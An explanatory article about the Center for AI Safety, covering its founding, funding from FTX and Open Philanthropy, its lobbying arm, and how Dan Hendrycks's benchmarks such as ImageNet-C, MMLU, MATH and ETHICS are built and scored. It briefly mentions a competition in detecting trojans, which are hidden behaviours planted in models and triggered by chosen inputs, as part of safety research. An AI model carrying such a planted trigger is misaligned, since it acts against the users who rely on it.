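# The Center for AI Safety: from Berkeley benchmark research to advocacy and policy

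## What is the Center for AI Safety, and who founded it?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that works to reduce large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, the year Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, completed his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Its staff run experiments on AI models, publish tests that other laboratories use to compare models, lend computing power to academic researchers and try to convince governments and the public that advanced AI could cause catastrophes. CAIS became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence warning that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Action Fund), lobbies on legislation.

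### Mission and size

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) states on its *About us* page that its mission is "to reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". These are risks of harm to a whole society, rather than to one user misled by a faulty answer. CAIS argues that such risks now rank among the world's priorities, and that safety work lags far behind the pace at which companies build new systems.

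CAIS divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. Its researchers look for dangerous behaviour in AI models and ways to remove it, study deception and other unethical conduct, and try to make models more reliable and harder to attack. Field-building means increasing the number of people who can do such research. For this, CAIS runs fellowships, competitions, workshops and courses, as well as a cluster of powerful computers for outside academics. Its advocacy includes public campaigns, technical advice to government bodies and advice to companies.

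The Center for AI Safety credits its programmes with 170 research papers, 300 students trained in technical safety and more than 500 machine learning researchers at its events. It doesn't date these figures, so they are of little use for judging its growth. It says its staff choose projects by estimating the likely impact of each idea, piloting the best ones and comparing the results with the forecast, and that they then expand the successes and drop the rest.

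The organisation behind this list began small. Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, a copy of the charity's federal tax return for 2022, shows that it was formed in April of that year and had a staff of five at year's end. Hendrycks worked full time as president for $119,465. Zhang was the unpaid treasurer, working about five hours a week, and Rune Tybirk Kvist held the third seat on the board. A 2023 TIME profile of Hendrycks reported "more than a dozen employees".

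CAIS spent much of that first year on field-building. Its workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, drew over 140 papers. CAIS also ran a competition in detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers with a chosen input. Seventy teams submitted more than 1,200 entries. A fellowship brought in philosophers to criticise existing arguments about AI risk and write their own papers.

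### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical Christian household in Marshfield, Missouri, and received a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018. In 2016, while a student there, he and Kevin Gimpel proposed GELU, his first widely used work. GELU is an activation function, the mathematical rule that each unit of a neural network applies to its input before passing the result on. It multiplies the input *x* by the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below *x*. Large positive inputs therefore pass through almost unchanged, large negative ones shrink to nearly zero, and the transition is smooth. According to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a speaker's biography from a Singapore government conference on AI, the models that use GELU include the influential language models BERT (2018) and GPT-3 (2020).

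He went on to Berkeley, where Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt supervised his doctorate from 2018 to 2022. There he built tests that became standard in the field, including MMLU and MATH for language models and ImageNet-C for image recognition. As SCAI notes, his funding came from the US National Science Foundation and an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy later became the largest known donor to CAIS.

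Hendrycks has said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped turn him towards safety. He told TIME in 2023 that "competitive pressures are the largest risk factor". He expected the worst of these pressures to come from rival militaries, and called companies "potentially a bit of a distraction". If countries entered an AI arms race, he told the magazine, he would put the odds of a disaster capable of wiping out most or all people at 80%. By then he was advising Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year.

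### What a benchmark is

Hendrycks earned his reputation among researchers largely through his benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For example, a benchmark might consist of 1,000 exam questions, each with four possible answers, and a model's score would be the share it answers correctly. Blind guessing earns about 25%, so a score of 30% indicates little knowledge of the subject, while 80% indicates a good deal. Because the questions and scoring rule stay the same, researchers can compare results from different models, even if different groups tested them years apart.

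Writing such a test gives its author influence over AI research. A company that releases a new model wants to show that it beats the competition, and the easiest way is to report scores on tests for which competitors have already published theirs. Each company that does so makes the test harder for the next one to leave out. The author gains citations and also decides for everyone else what counts as improvement: which subjects to include, whether a confident wrong answer loses more points than a blank, and whether a vision system has to cope with blurred photographs as well as clean ones. (Researchers use the term "robustness" for keeping accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data.) Engineers who try to raise the score are then working on the problem the author chose.

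Building a benchmark appeals to people who worry about dangerous models because a small group with no model of its own can redirect the effort of much larger groups. This works only if others adopt the benchmark, and most are never adopted. A benchmark can also become saturated, which means the best models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. On the imaginary exam above, scores of 97.5% and 98% differ by five questions, and a few wrong entries in the answer key could account for the whole gap.

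### A charity and a lobbying organisation

CAIS has set itself up to fit American tax law, which treats research and lobbying differently. In its terms of use, the Center for AI Safety (2025) describes itself as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a charity exempt from income tax under that section of the Internal Revenue Code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns and cannot make lobbying a substantial part of its activities.

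Lobbying here means only trying to influence specific legislation. A charity can publish research or collect signatures for a general warning about AI without lobbying, because neither activity is aimed at a particular bill. Charities that want a clearer limit than the word "substantial" can opt for a sliding cap on lobbying expenses. The cap is 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the remainder, up to a total of $1 million.

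The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" organisations. These organisations are exempt from income tax, but their donors get no charitable deduction. They may lobby for their cause without limit and take part in election campaigns, as long as campaigning is not their main activity.

The Action Fund's 2024 spending shows why the second category was useful. It spent $2,394,762 that year, including $501,237 on lobbying fees, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax returns. A charity of the same size that had chosen the sliding cap could have spent at most about $270,000 on lobbying. That year, the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it alongside the legislator who carries it. CAIS itself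 had reported no lobbying fees in 2022.

CAIS does research, field-building and general advocacy, while the Action Fund handles bills. Hendrycks is president of both. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* lists Bri Treece as the charity's chief operating officer, and Cause IQ also lists Treece as the Action Fund's secretary in 2023. Others did the Action Fund's day-to-day work. Its 2024 return, in Siviq, lists Varun Krovi as full-time executive director and Nathan Calvin as senior policy counsel, with Hendrycks unpaid at about five hours a week. The Action Fund had four employees and two voting board members, one of them independent. It answered "no" to the form's question about whether it was related to another organisation, but the tax authorities define that relation mainly by formal control, which a shared president does not by itself establish.

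The two organisations also describe their purposes differently. On its website, the Action Fund says it aims to maintain American leadership in AI and guard against threats to national security. That wording is closer to what members of Congress are used to hearing, and it doesn't mention the risk of extinction. On its tax return, however, the Action Fund used almost the same words as CAIS, promising policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence".

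### Where the money came from

CAIS took in $6,660,060 in 2022 and spent $816,760, according to Intellispect's copy of its tax return. Almost all of the income came from donations. CAIS ended the year with $5.9 million in cash.

Much of that money probably came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given generously to work on AI risk. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. The figure comes from a motion that FTX's new managers filed in the Delaware bankruptcy court on 25 October 2023. The payments ran from May to September, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

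Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* dates a first grant of $5,160,000 to November 2022, but that sum plus the FTX transfers would far exceed the income CAIS reported for the year. The difference is probably due to timing. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, booked the $5.16 million in 2023, according to the tax filings listed in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. If CAIS also counted it in 2023, nearly all of its 2022 income could have come from FTX. CAIS's tax return does not name donors, so this is an inference.

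Bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some of the payments a company made before its collapse and use the money to repay creditors. In a court motion, the FTX estate sought documents from CAIS about the transfers and said that CAIS had rejected its requests. The motion was not a lawsuit to recover the money. *FTX examiner report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people in AI safety, put the estate's recoveries at about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, all without litigation. Another post there, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, gave November 2024 as the deadline for suing recipients, except any that had agreed to extend it. Neither post names CAIS, which may have repaid the money, settled for part of it or kept it.

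In February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 to CAIS for the philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*. In April it recommended another $4,025,729 for general support, according to Good Ventures. It then ended its funding with a final grant of $1,866,559, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* describes as enough for approximately one year of operations. Including an earlier grant, the four grants totaled about $12.5 million in under twelve months.

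Later funding was smaller and came from more varied sources. The grants that Grantable found in funders' filings fell from $10.7 million in 2023 to $2.3 million in 2024, though its list is incomplete and omits both the fellowship grant and the exit grant. The largest item for 2024 is $1,050,540 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages accounts for private donors, so the original donor is not named. Georgetown University passed on $360,869 as a subaward, and OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research. Cause IQ also lists a grant of $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that relies heavily on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists the same amount for CAIS, and the two entries may record a single gift.

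The Action Fund grew as these grants to the charity shrank. According to Cause IQ, it raised $718,870 in 2023, its first year, and spent $139,139. In 2024 its income reached $3,577,153 and its spending rose seventeenfold. Nearly three quarters of that spending went to outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors, according to Siviq. The public copy of the return omits the donors' names.

### Timeline

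| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel publish the GELU activation function. |
| September 2020 | Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley and elsewhere publish the MMLU benchmark. |
| April 2022 | CAIS forms in San Francisco. |
| November 2022 | FTX goes bankrupt; Open Philanthropy awards CAIS its first grant. |
| 30 May 2023 | CAIS publishes the Statement on AI Risk. |
| 2023 | The Action Fund begins work as a separate organisation. |
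| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy makes its exit grant; the FTX estate seeks a subpoena against CAIS. |
| February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, with the Action Fund as a co-sponsor. |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| January 2025 | CAIS and the company Scale AI release the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. |
| March 2025 | Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy of deterrence between states over AI. |
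| 18 November 2026 | The MisAnthropic Statement appears, with the claim that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. |

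## What did Hendrycks build at Berkeley, and how do the tests work?

At Berkeley, Hendrycks and his collaborators built three widely used tests for image classifiers and three for language models. A classifier is a model that assigns each input a class from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly" or "candle". Researchers usually test one by setting aside part of the labelled data before training and counting how many of those examples the trained model gets right. Because these examples come from the same source as the training data, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will handle blurred photographs, drawings or objects that are not on its list. The image tests measure how well classifiers handle such inputs. The language tests cover academic and professional subjects, competition mathematics and everyday moral judgement.

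### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks did the earliest of this work before Berkeley, at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, looked for a simple way to detect when a classifier is probably wrong. A classifier can pick the wrong class for an ordinary input. It can also receive an input from a different source than its training data, such as a street scene when it has only learned handwritten digits. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and often none of the classes the classifier has learned fits them.

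A classifier's final step produces one raw score per class, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(*y* = *k* | *x*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)]

Here *x* is the input and *y* its class. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest of these probabilities as a confidence score:

*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*(*y* = *k* | *x*)

If three classes have the invented raw scores 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so *s*, the highest probability, is 0.84. With raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, *s* is only 0.51. A hospital could set a threshold of 0.7 and send every scan with a lower *s* to a doctor. The method needs no new training because the classifier already computes these probabilities.

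The score is useful only for ranking predictions, however. The exponential function turns small differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities, so classifiers often look far too confident. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its highest probability averaged 91%. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 80% on the images it got wrong. The ranking is still useful because correct answers tend to have even higher probabilities.

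The two researchers evaluated the ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) because it does not depend on where the user puts the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar example scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing yields 50% and perfect separation yields 100%. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5 (again, invented numbers), the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

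AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is when mistakes are rare. The digit classifier got only 1.69% of its test images wrong, and the softmax score separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 97%. Anyone using the score to find the mistakes would still have had many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mistakes, and recall is the share of all mistakes that get flagged. For the digit classifier's mistakes, the AUPR was 48%, compared with 1.7% for flagging at random.

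The method did well when the unfamiliar inputs looked very different from the familiar ones, separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did much worse when the two were similar. For a model that labels parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles, the AUROC was 80% on words from tweets and only 61% on words from weblogs, whose prose is closer to a newspaper's.

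Hendrycks and Gimpel called their method a baseline because they hoped others would beat it, and they set out standard tasks and measures for comparison. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap in softmax scores between familiar and unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN cut the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 34.7% to 4.3%. Yet *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the softmax score as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat. Both findings can be true, since a method can perform much better in one setting and lose its advantage in others. The survey also credits the 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

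### ImageNet-C: damaged photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its best-known version has 1,000 classes. For much of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in computer vision by the error rate on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made damaged copies of ImageNet's validation images, which are images kept out of training. They called the result ImageNet-C and used 15 types of corruption:

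- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the grain of a photograph taken in poor light or the specks left by data errors
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the validation set. Researchers should not train on these corruptions, because the test measures how a classifier handles damage that is new to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for adjusting settings before the test.

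At the time, most research on robustness tested worst-case performance using adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters very slightly to do the most harm to a particular classifier's accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead measured a classifier's average accuracy on ordinary images with ordinary corruptions.

A simple average of the error rates would have a flaw. Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so the hardest corruptions would dominate the result. The two researchers therefore divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. For a classifier *f* and a corruption type *c*, with *E* as the error rate and *s* as the severity, the corruption error is:

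CE(*f*, *c*) = [sum of *E*(*f*, *s*, *c*) for *s* = 1 to 5] / [sum of *E*(AlexNet, *s*, *c*) for *s* = 1 to 5]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better. The following example uses invented numbers and only two corruption types.

| Classifier and corruption | Error at severities 1 to 5 (%) | Sum | Error on clean images (%) |
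|---|---|---|---|
| New model, fog | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 200 | 10 |
| AlexNet, fog | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 300 | 40 |
| New model, brightness | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 80 | 10 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 42, 45, 48, 51, 54 | 240 | 40 |

The new model's corruption error is 200/300, or 66.7%, for fog and 80/240, or 33.3%, for brightness. Its mCE is the average of the two, 50%.

The new model's good score partly reflects its large lead on clean images. To separate that lead from robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from every error rate and so compares only how much each model gets worse. In the example, fog adds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points to the new model's error, 150 in all, but only 100 to AlexNet's, so the relative corruption error for fog is 150%. For brightness it is 30/40, or 75%, and the average is 112.5%. The new model makes fewer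 mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops more from its clean level.

Real networks showed the same pattern. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was also better than AlexNet's, at 76.7%, but its relative mCE was slightly worse, at 105.0%. Years of work on network design had made classifiers more accurate without making them better at coping with damaged images, and nobody could have seen this from clean accuracy alone.

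The more accurate of two networks on clean images can also be the less robust one. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error rate (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%). Larger networks did better still, with ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%, so the stagnation ended with some of the newest designs of the time.

A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding or tilting. The score measures how often the predicted class changes. When the images changed gradually in scale, the small network ResNet-18 changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

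*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. ImageNet-P does include rotation and shifting, but it measures whether a classifier's answers stay the same, not whether they are correct. Seven of the 15 types of damage in ImageNet-C are noise or blur, so a method that helps with those can lower the mCE substantially while doing little for the rest. All the damage is computer-generated, and critics doubted that gains on it would carry over to real photographs.

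### ImageNet-A: photographs that a classifier gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used only real, unaltered photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They suspected that ImageNet's test images were too easy, because many are clear close-ups and the background often hints at the answer. For example, a classifier can label a cow correctly because of the green pasture around it.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and his colleagues picked 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that every mistake would be a gross one. They downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their pictures, and had two versions of ResNet-50 classify ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version got even one crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear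 and chose the clearest pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and 80 went into the test. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images.

People selected the images in ImageNet-A because ResNet-50 failed on them, so ResNet-50 was bound to do badly, but other networks failed too. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection, got about 2% of ImageNet-A right, although ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. The graduate students who built the test scored about 90% by the paper's estimate. The networks evidently shared weaknesses. They associated snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Classifiers labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

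ImageNet-A measures performance on a chosen set of hard cases and cannot show how common such cases are. The filter removed about nine in ten of the dragonfly pictures, so these results do not mean that classifiers fail on 98% of real photographs.

The usual remedies did little. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small alterations by an attacker, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. The best method of altering the training images raised it to 7.3%, and ten times as much labelled data raised it to 11.41%. Changing the network's design helped more. DeiT-base, a vision transformer whose design is based on that of language models, reached 28.2%. Some of the difficulty was therefore specific to the kind of network the researchers had used to filter the images.

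The same paper includes ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images from classes outside the usual ImageNet list. Hendrycks and colleagues kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a familiar class with high confidence, so they were selecting cases where the softmax baseline fails. The baseline's AUPR for ResNet-50 was 16.2%, slightly below the 16.67% expected from guessing. They left ODIN out of the comparison because users have to tune it on out-of-distribution examples.

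### ImageNet-R: drawings, toys and tattoos

The people who collected the original ImageNet were told to accept only photographs. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) instead gathered 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, sculptures, cartoons and plush toys. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowdworkers discard irrelevant results and had graduate students check the rest.

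A rendition keeps an object's shape and changes its texture. People recognise line drawings of scenes as quickly and accurately as photographs. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Much of its accuracy on photographs must therefore have depended on cues that drawings lack, such as fur, feathers and surface pattern.

Hendrycks and colleagues used this result to answer the doubts about artificial damage. Their new method, DeepAugment, passes training images through another network while disturbing that network's internal calculations, which produces strange but recognisable pictures. Combined with an older method for altering training images, it lowered the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%. The older method also helps on ImageNet-C, so at least some gains on artificial damage carry over to ImageNet-R. The researchers then collected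 1,000 photographs with real blur and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on real blur.

In the same study, error rates roughly doubled when the researchers trained classifiers on shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France, and no method helped much. A classifier that handles changes in texture can still do poorly when the location changes, so no single test can show that it is robust.

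These error rates describe networks from 2019 and 2020. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, classified 77.1% of ImageNet-A and 88.9% of ImageNet-R correctly. The ImageNet-R figure calls for some caution because internet images include many drawings and toys, so a model trained on them has already been trained on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 about a network trained on Instagram pictures.

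### MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects

By 2020, language models were reaching near-top scores on benchmarks almost as fast as researchers could write them. The best models outscored people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and on its harder successor in about the same time. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argued that such tests covered skills almost every child has, while the models had been trained on vast amounts of specialised text. Their benchmark, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

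Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. Every subject has at least 100 test questions.

Each question has four options. The model receives a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and then the question, which ends with the word "Answer:". The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next output, and count the most probable letter as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would average 25%.

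The benchmark has two human reference points. Crowdworkers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, without testing a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile score on each underlying exam, about 87% for the medical one, and made an educated guess where they had no such figure.

The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that had trained on other question-answering tests, did best with 48.9%. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. It could state the order of operations in arithmetic and still get (1 + 1) × 2 wrong. In some subjects, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

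OpenAI has since reported MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 92.3% for o1 in September 2024, the latter above the expert estimate. There is no official date for when the benchmark became saturated, but 2024 is a reasonable one. In 2026, any leading model is expected to score high on MMLU, so the test no longer shows which is better.

### The errors in MMLU

As scores approached the top, mistakes in the answer key began to matter. Critics had pointed some out in 2023, and Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) systematically counted such mistakes in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Fourteen experts rechecked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. They first checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the official key.

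More than 9% of the rechecked questions had an error. Because the sample gave small subjects as much weight as large ones, Gema and colleagues adjusted for size and estimated that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The errors are concentrated in a few subjects:

- In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had an error, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key.
- In college chemistry and logical fallacies, the figure was above 20%. Some chemistry questions had lost an option because the software that copied them mistook part of the question for option A.
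- In formal logic, where it was above 10%, one question accepts a formula and rejects an equivalent one that differs only in its brackets.
- In econometrics, most questions were fine, but one refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in it.

Some of these verdicts are matters of judgement. The experts agreed perfectly on which formal logic questions had errors, but their agreement on virology questions was only 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

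Gema and colleagues also reported that removing the faulty questions changed the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, rose from 16th to first place in virology. This is weak evidence, because only 43 sound virology questions remained, so one more correct answer adds 2.3 points, which was the whole gap between first and fifth. The scores on all questions also come from a different source, the public leaderboard HELM. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. Removing questions could cause a drop that large only if more than 80 of the 100 were removed, so the likelier cause is a difference in how the two groups ran the test. The results do show that small gaps between models on MMLU mean very little.

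In professional law and formal logic, several models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which suggests that their training data included some of the questions. Correct reasoning should usually lead to a different answer from a wrong key, so a model that matches the key may have memorised it with the question from a website during training. Memorisation isn't the only explanation, since some faulty questions are merely unclear and still have a most plausible answer.

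### MATH: competition problems

MMLU has only a few hundred questions about mathematics, and a model can guess. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. They put 7,500 into a training set and kept 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects at five levels of difficulty, and each comes with a full written solution. One of the easier ones asks how many different pairs Tom can choose from a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. (The answer is 7.)

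The model puts its final answer in a "boxed" command. A program compares the contents of the box with the answer key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Guessing is almost useless, and no person has to read the model's working.

To compare with human performance, the researchers gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A computer science doctoral student who did not like mathematics got 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, losing marks only through arithmetic slips. The researchers acknowledged that such a small sample gives only a rough guide.

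The first models tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-3. It had been trained on AMPS, a collection of over five million simpler exercises that Hendrycks and colleagues released with the test. Models were less accurate when asked to write out their steps before answering. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. The researchers calculated that if that trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 40%. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹. They concluded that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that the field would need new algorithms.

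Models passed 40% long before they reached anything close to that size. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.8% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. The company wrote that leading models did too well on the test for it to distinguish between them, so 2024 is a fair date for saturation here too. The forecast was right that progress would take more than size, but it did not predict how quickly the new methods would arrive, or that writing out the steps, which had hurt accuracy in 2021, would become central to them. Some of the gain may also come from memorization, since many of the problems and solutions were already on a public website when the test appeared.

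Researchers have since moved to harder problems. *MathNet* (2026) presents 30,676 mathematical Olympiad problems from 47 countries and in 17 languages. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 78.4% of the problems in the paper's benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Five years earlier, the best model had failed on more than 90% of problems from high school competitions.

### ETHICS: everyday moral judgements

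ETHICS appeared in August 2020, a month before MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted to measure whether a language model can predict the moral judgements that most people would make. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on risks from advanced AI, paid for the dataset. It contains more than 130,000 examples in five tasks, each drawn from a tradition in moral philosophy or from common opinion:

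- **Justice:** decide whether a reason for treating someone differently, or for saying that they deserve something, is reasonable.
- **Virtue:** decide whether a character in a short scene shows a given trait, such as honesty or rudeness.
- **Deontology (duties and rules):** decide whether an excuse for refusing a request is acceptable, or whether a duty really belongs to a role. A teacher should give students feedback but need not cook them dinner.
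- **Utilitarianism (well-being):** decide which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.
- **Commonsense morality:** decide whether the narrator did something clearly wrong.

Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples. Other workers then relabelled them, and the researchers dropped those without strong agreement. For most tasks, at least four out of five workers had to agree. The longer commonsense stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. To be included, a story needed at least 100 votes, with 95% on one side.

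The scoring differs by task, with plain accuracy used for commonsense morality. For justice, virtue and duties, examples come in groups with slightly different wording, and the model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. Justice groups have four yes-or-no questions, so random guessing gets a whole group right once in 16 tries, a score of 6.3%. For well-being, the model gives each situation *s* a number *U*(*s*). If people prefer *s*₁ to *s*₂, the model is right when *U*(*s*₁) is greater than *U*(*s*₂).

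The test has a normal and a hard version. To make the hard one, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on part of the data and kept the examples on which the models did worst. The best early model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the normal version and 47.9% on the hard one. GPT-3 got 39.3% and 32.3% after seeing only a few examples. Guessing gets 24.2% on both.

People supply the answer key for ETHICS, so a human reference score measures how far other people agree with the key. The researchers had workers in India relabel the short commonsense examples, and their majority answer matched the key 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the disagreements, though some may reflect real differences between cultures. They deliberately left out hard moral questions, such as those about mercy killing. Models struggled to tell a separate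 set of about 1,000 disputed stories from clear ones, and the best had an AUROC of 69%.

A model with a decent score could still make strange judgements. One model rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. Wording also affected the ratings, so a half-full cup scored higher than a half-empty one.

ETHICS has no clear date of saturation. AI companies seldom report ETHICS scores when they release a model, so it lacks a series of comparable scores like those for MMLU and MATH. The 2020 results come from models several generations old, so they are not a reliable guide to what a leading model would score in 2026.

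### What the tests have in common

All six tests initially left models plenty of room for improvement. First scores on ImageNet-A and the hard version of ETHICS were low partly because the researchers had chosen some examples that particular models failed on. That does not explain the low scores on MATH. Hendrycks later made difficulty a goal of Humanity's Last Exam too, and he regarded this kind of work as part of AI safety.

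Each test also yields a single score that a computer can calculate without a human judge. In the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues explained that they used multiple choice because freely written text is notoriously hard to grade. But a model can reach the right answer in MATH through faulty reasoning, and it can predict people's moral verdicts in ETHICS without following them in its own behaviour.

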